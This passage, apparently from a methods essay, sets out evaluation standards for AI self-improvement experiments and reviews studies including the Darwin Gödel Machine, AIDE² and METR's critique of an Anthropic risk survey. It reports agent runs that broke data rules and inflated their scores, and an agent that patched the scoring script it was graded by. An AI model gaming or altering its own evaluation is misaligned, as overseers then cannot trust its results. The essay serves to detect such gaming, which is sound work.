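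Negative results need intervals too. In a separate preregistered study, Ding and colleagues tested whether cutting off network access during grading makes SWE-bench Pro reject patches it had accepted. They had decided in advance that a rejection rate of 3 per cent would matter. The benchmark rejected none of the 59 patches that the change could have affected, but a true rate of 3 per cent would still produce that result about one time in six. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence would have taken 99 patches without a rejection. The team therefore reported that its hypothesis was unsupported and the risk unresolved. A sceptic who runs a loop three times and sees no gain should likewise report how large a gain those runs could have missed.

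#### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment on late flights, ten of the 312 main runs broke the rules on using data. Five trained on a labelled file that the agents could use only to check their work, and five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study, so anyone who kept the highest-scoring program would have kept one that broke the rules. Excluding the ten runs lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

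Experimenters can prevent both violations by keeping the labels behind an interface that returns only a score, and by checking whether the prediction for one flight changes when the other flights in the batch change.

AIDE² shows the value of a score hidden from the agents. Srikanth and colleagues report that about a quarter of the rewrites the loop graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the scores the agents could see. A loop that used only those visible scores would have accepted many of these rewrites.

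Sometimes a fixed evaluator becomes too easy to satisfy. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system in which the evaluator also improves. The evaluator stays fixed during each phase, and a new one replaces it only if the new one does better on examples with trusted answers. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores. An experiment with this design can count as evidence of self-improvement if the team also scores the first and last agents with the same evaluator.

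#### What to log and where to test

A log should include failed and rejected trials, and the rule behind each decision. The Darwin Gödel Machine's public archive is unusually complete, but Ding and colleagues could not reconstruct all of the search from it. The published code requires a new agent to solve a minimum number of its first ten tasks before further testing, yet 38 of the 89 new agents in the archive had solved fewer. Outsiders can check the final scores but not every choice that led to them. The log should also record the software environment. When the team rebuilt the environments for the 1,929 stored evaluations, 16 verdicts changed.

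Unseen tasks should differ from the original ones in ways that matter in practice. The flight agents tuned their programs on data from 2005 and 2006. On flights from 2007, the finished programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting program.

An experiment that changes training should test three model sizes, each using at least ten times the compute of the next smaller one. Two sizes can show that an advantage shrank, but not whether it will level off or fall to zero. An experiment that changes a scaffold should instead test it with three language models of clearly different ability, including one near the frontier.

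### What an outside reviewer found lacking

Companies also make claims about self-improvement, including that it is not close. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

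Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so the survey could not distinguish an employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent from one who thought it was 1 per cent.

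Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. After following up with those five, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

METR considered the selective follow-up a minor issue and saw no sign of strong pressure on the employees, but it creates the same bias as rerunning only the experiments with disappointing scores. If a company rechecks only the answers that suggest high risk, even honest corrections can only lower the estimated risk. The survey also asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. METR also doubted that employees could judge this accurately, because its own trials had found that programmers misjudge how much AI affects their work.

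Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without being able to replace a researcher. For example, it could do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which might show such a speed-up earlier. It also asked for the survey to have a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1 per cent.

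METR agreed that the risk was very low mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

### How four studies score

The table applies the nine standards to the Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE², Karpathy's two-day autoresearch run, and Ye and colleagues' test of note-taking agents, which had a negative result. "Undisclosed" means the published accounts don't settle the matter.

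| Standard | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² | Autoresearch | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated whole-loop runs | Partly met: three on Polyglot, one on SWE-bench | Partly met: three, with held-out tests for one | Unmet: one long run | Partly met: three runs per comparison |
| Fresh test of the final version | Partly met: a second benchmark, but no new SWE-bench score | Met: four held-out benchmarks | Undisclosed: number of runs at 24 layers | Met: averages of all runs, with no picking of the best |
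| Tuned baseline, same budget | Unmet: weak starting agent | Partly met: human-built rival, but no independent rewrites | Unmet: only later studies added one | Partly met: strong plain agent, unmatched budgets |
| Factorial ablation | Partly met: three of four combinations | Unmet | Unmet: about 20 changes in one bundle | Partly met: three additions, separately and together |
| Evaluator out of reach | Partly met: the proposing model saw private tests | Partly met: hidden scores, but an agent patched a scoring script | Partly met: separate file, protected by an instruction | Met: fixed scoring functions, some with bugs |
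| Log of trials and costs | Partly met: public archive and costs, with gaps | Partly met: a plot of the grades, but no total cost | Partly met: a record of accepted changes | Partly met: public code and data, but no cost in the main text |
| Three model sizes | Partly met: other models, including a newer one | Partly met: three models, on two of the four benchmarks | Partly met: two depths | Partly met: extra tests with other models |
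| Later generations as improvers | Partly met: a run with a fixed editor | Partly met: one later version, three runs | Unmet | Unmet |
| Outside replication | Partly met: stored patches only | Unmet | Partly met: similar searches by other teams | Partly met: itself a retest of two published methods |

A study needs only the tests for the claims it makes, so adding up the marks would be misleading. Ye and colleagues made no claim about compounding, so they had no reason to compare generations. Karpathy released autoresearch as a small open project, and the standards it doesn't meet matter only when other people cite it as evidence of something larger.

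In AIDE², the final agent repaired a faulty scoring script. The repair was legitimate, but it means that an agent could affect how the loop scored it, so some of the rise in the grade could come from the repair rather than from better research. The gains on the outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

Ye and colleagues' result depends partly on how well the note-taking agents were set up. The researchers gave the agents the true result of each task, which helped them, but at first left out basic facts about their environment. The agents wrote notes recommending programming interfaces, although they could only use a web browser. Adding clearer instructions, feedback from the websites and the scoring criteria recovered 31 per cent of the performance the agents had lost when the tasks came in shuffled order. The negative finding therefore held in a fairer test, though it was weaker.

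Some of the gaps would be cheap to fill. Running the Darwin Gödel Machine's first and final agents four more times each on all 200 SWE-bench tasks would cost about $9,300, at about $350 per 60 tasks. That is less than half the cost of the original search. A factorial ablation of AIDE²'s final agent could test all eight combinations of keeping or removing its search rule, short prompts and safeguards. Testing one version on three of the four outside benchmarks costs about $875 under the spending limits that Srikanth and colleagues used, so testing all eight would cost about $7,000.

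### Repeating the whole loop is expensive

Four complete runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and four with a fixed editor would together cost about $128,000. Srikanth and colleagues say cost kept them from settling their ignition test, which would need more runs of the outer loop and a full set of outside tests for each final agent. Few university groups could pay for either set of experiments.

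Pairing can reduce the number of runs. If paired runs have a correlation of c, a comparison needs about

n ≈ 16σ²(1 − c)/δ²

pairs, where σ is the spread between runs and δ is the gain to detect. A correlation of 0.5 halves the cost. When the loop trains small models, both methods can share the same seeds. Seeds do less for agents on hosted language models. In the flight experiment, the seed number was only a label that nothing in the code read. Experimenters can still pair the starting versions, the tasks and their order, although c may be close to zero if early luck sends the paired runs in different directions. A few pilot pairs would show whether pairing helps.

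Another way to save money is to stop early. Suppose a comparison needs 20 runs per arm. The team could instead plan for 22, check the results once after 11, and stop if the p-value is below 0.029. If the true gain is as large as planned, the experiment will stop at the halfway check nearly half the time and average about 17 runs per arm. If the gain is twice as large, it will almost always stop at 11. The team has to fix this rule in advance, because checking twice at the usual 0.05 would raise the rate of false positives to about 8 per cent.

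Researchers can also use cheaper loops to test questions about method. At list prices, one run of the flight task cost between $0.08 and $1.86, depending on the agent, so 56 runs would cost at most about $104. Such a study can show whether a new selection rule makes results more consistent, though not how well an expensive loop works.

A team that can run the experiment only once can still retest the result carefully and publish the narrower claim that this particular agent is better than the old one. That claim is useful to anyone who wants to use the agent.

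### Companies keep their methods secret

Most of the standards concern the experiment's design, which a company can disclose without revealing a valuable training method. It can publish the number of runs, the interval, the baseline's budget and the number of trials behind the best result.

Companies can also commit to a protocol without publishing it. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If a company publishes the protocol's hash before an experiment, an outside reviewer can later confirm that the company's protocol file hasn't changed. Ding and colleagues similarly released hashes in place of patches that other people had written.

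METR's review of the February report shows how confidential access can work. Its staff saw non-public material and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions as part of an earlier review. Anthropic could redact sensitive passages or veto publication, but did neither. A veto is a serious weakness because readers can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked. The arrangement reduced that problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

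If a company claims self-improvement but discloses neither the experiment's design nor a reviewer's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the experiment met these standards, and they should not assume that it failed to. The claim may be true, but the announcement alone gives them little reason to change a forecast.

### Strict standards could delay a warning

Running a loop four times need not take longer than running it once, because the runs can happen in parallel. But tests on three sizes of model and replication by an outside team could take months. If research were accelerating, the full results might arrive too late to be useful.

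Raising an alarm should require less evidence than stating a finding. An alarm could require only a fresh test of the result, a human check that the agent did not game the evaluator, and a report of how many trials were run. The factorial ablation, tests on larger models and outside replication can come later, because they explain a gain or show how far it extends, and nobody needs to know either before investigating further.

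The statistical threshold can also be lower. If a team accepts a false-alarm rate of one in five instead of one in 20, and tests only for a change in the worrying direction, the number of runs per arm needed for 80 per cent power falls from about 16σ²/δ² to 6σ²/δ², where σ is the spread between runs and δ is the gain to be detected. Detecting a gain as large as the spread then takes six runs per arm instead of 16. If there is no real acceleration, a team running five such tests a year should expect about one false alarm.

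That rate is acceptable only if responding to an alarm takes few resources. A reasonable response would be to start the full set of tests, bring in an outside reviewer and monitor the agents more closely. More demanding precautions should depend on the probability and size of the harm, and need not wait for a finding.

A company that says a risk is very low should meet the full standard for a finding, not the lighter one. A false alarm leads to more testing, which will probably expose the mistake, but a false assurance gives people a reason to stop testing.

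Anthropic's survey shows how the two standards would work together. Five of 16 employees chose something other than the lowest answer, which is enough to raise an alarm but far from enough to report a finding. Under these standards, the company would then have asked all 16, and more of their colleagues, a more precise question before reporting a result. METR later agreed that the risk was very low, so the alarm would probably have been false, and the main extra work would have been a second survey.
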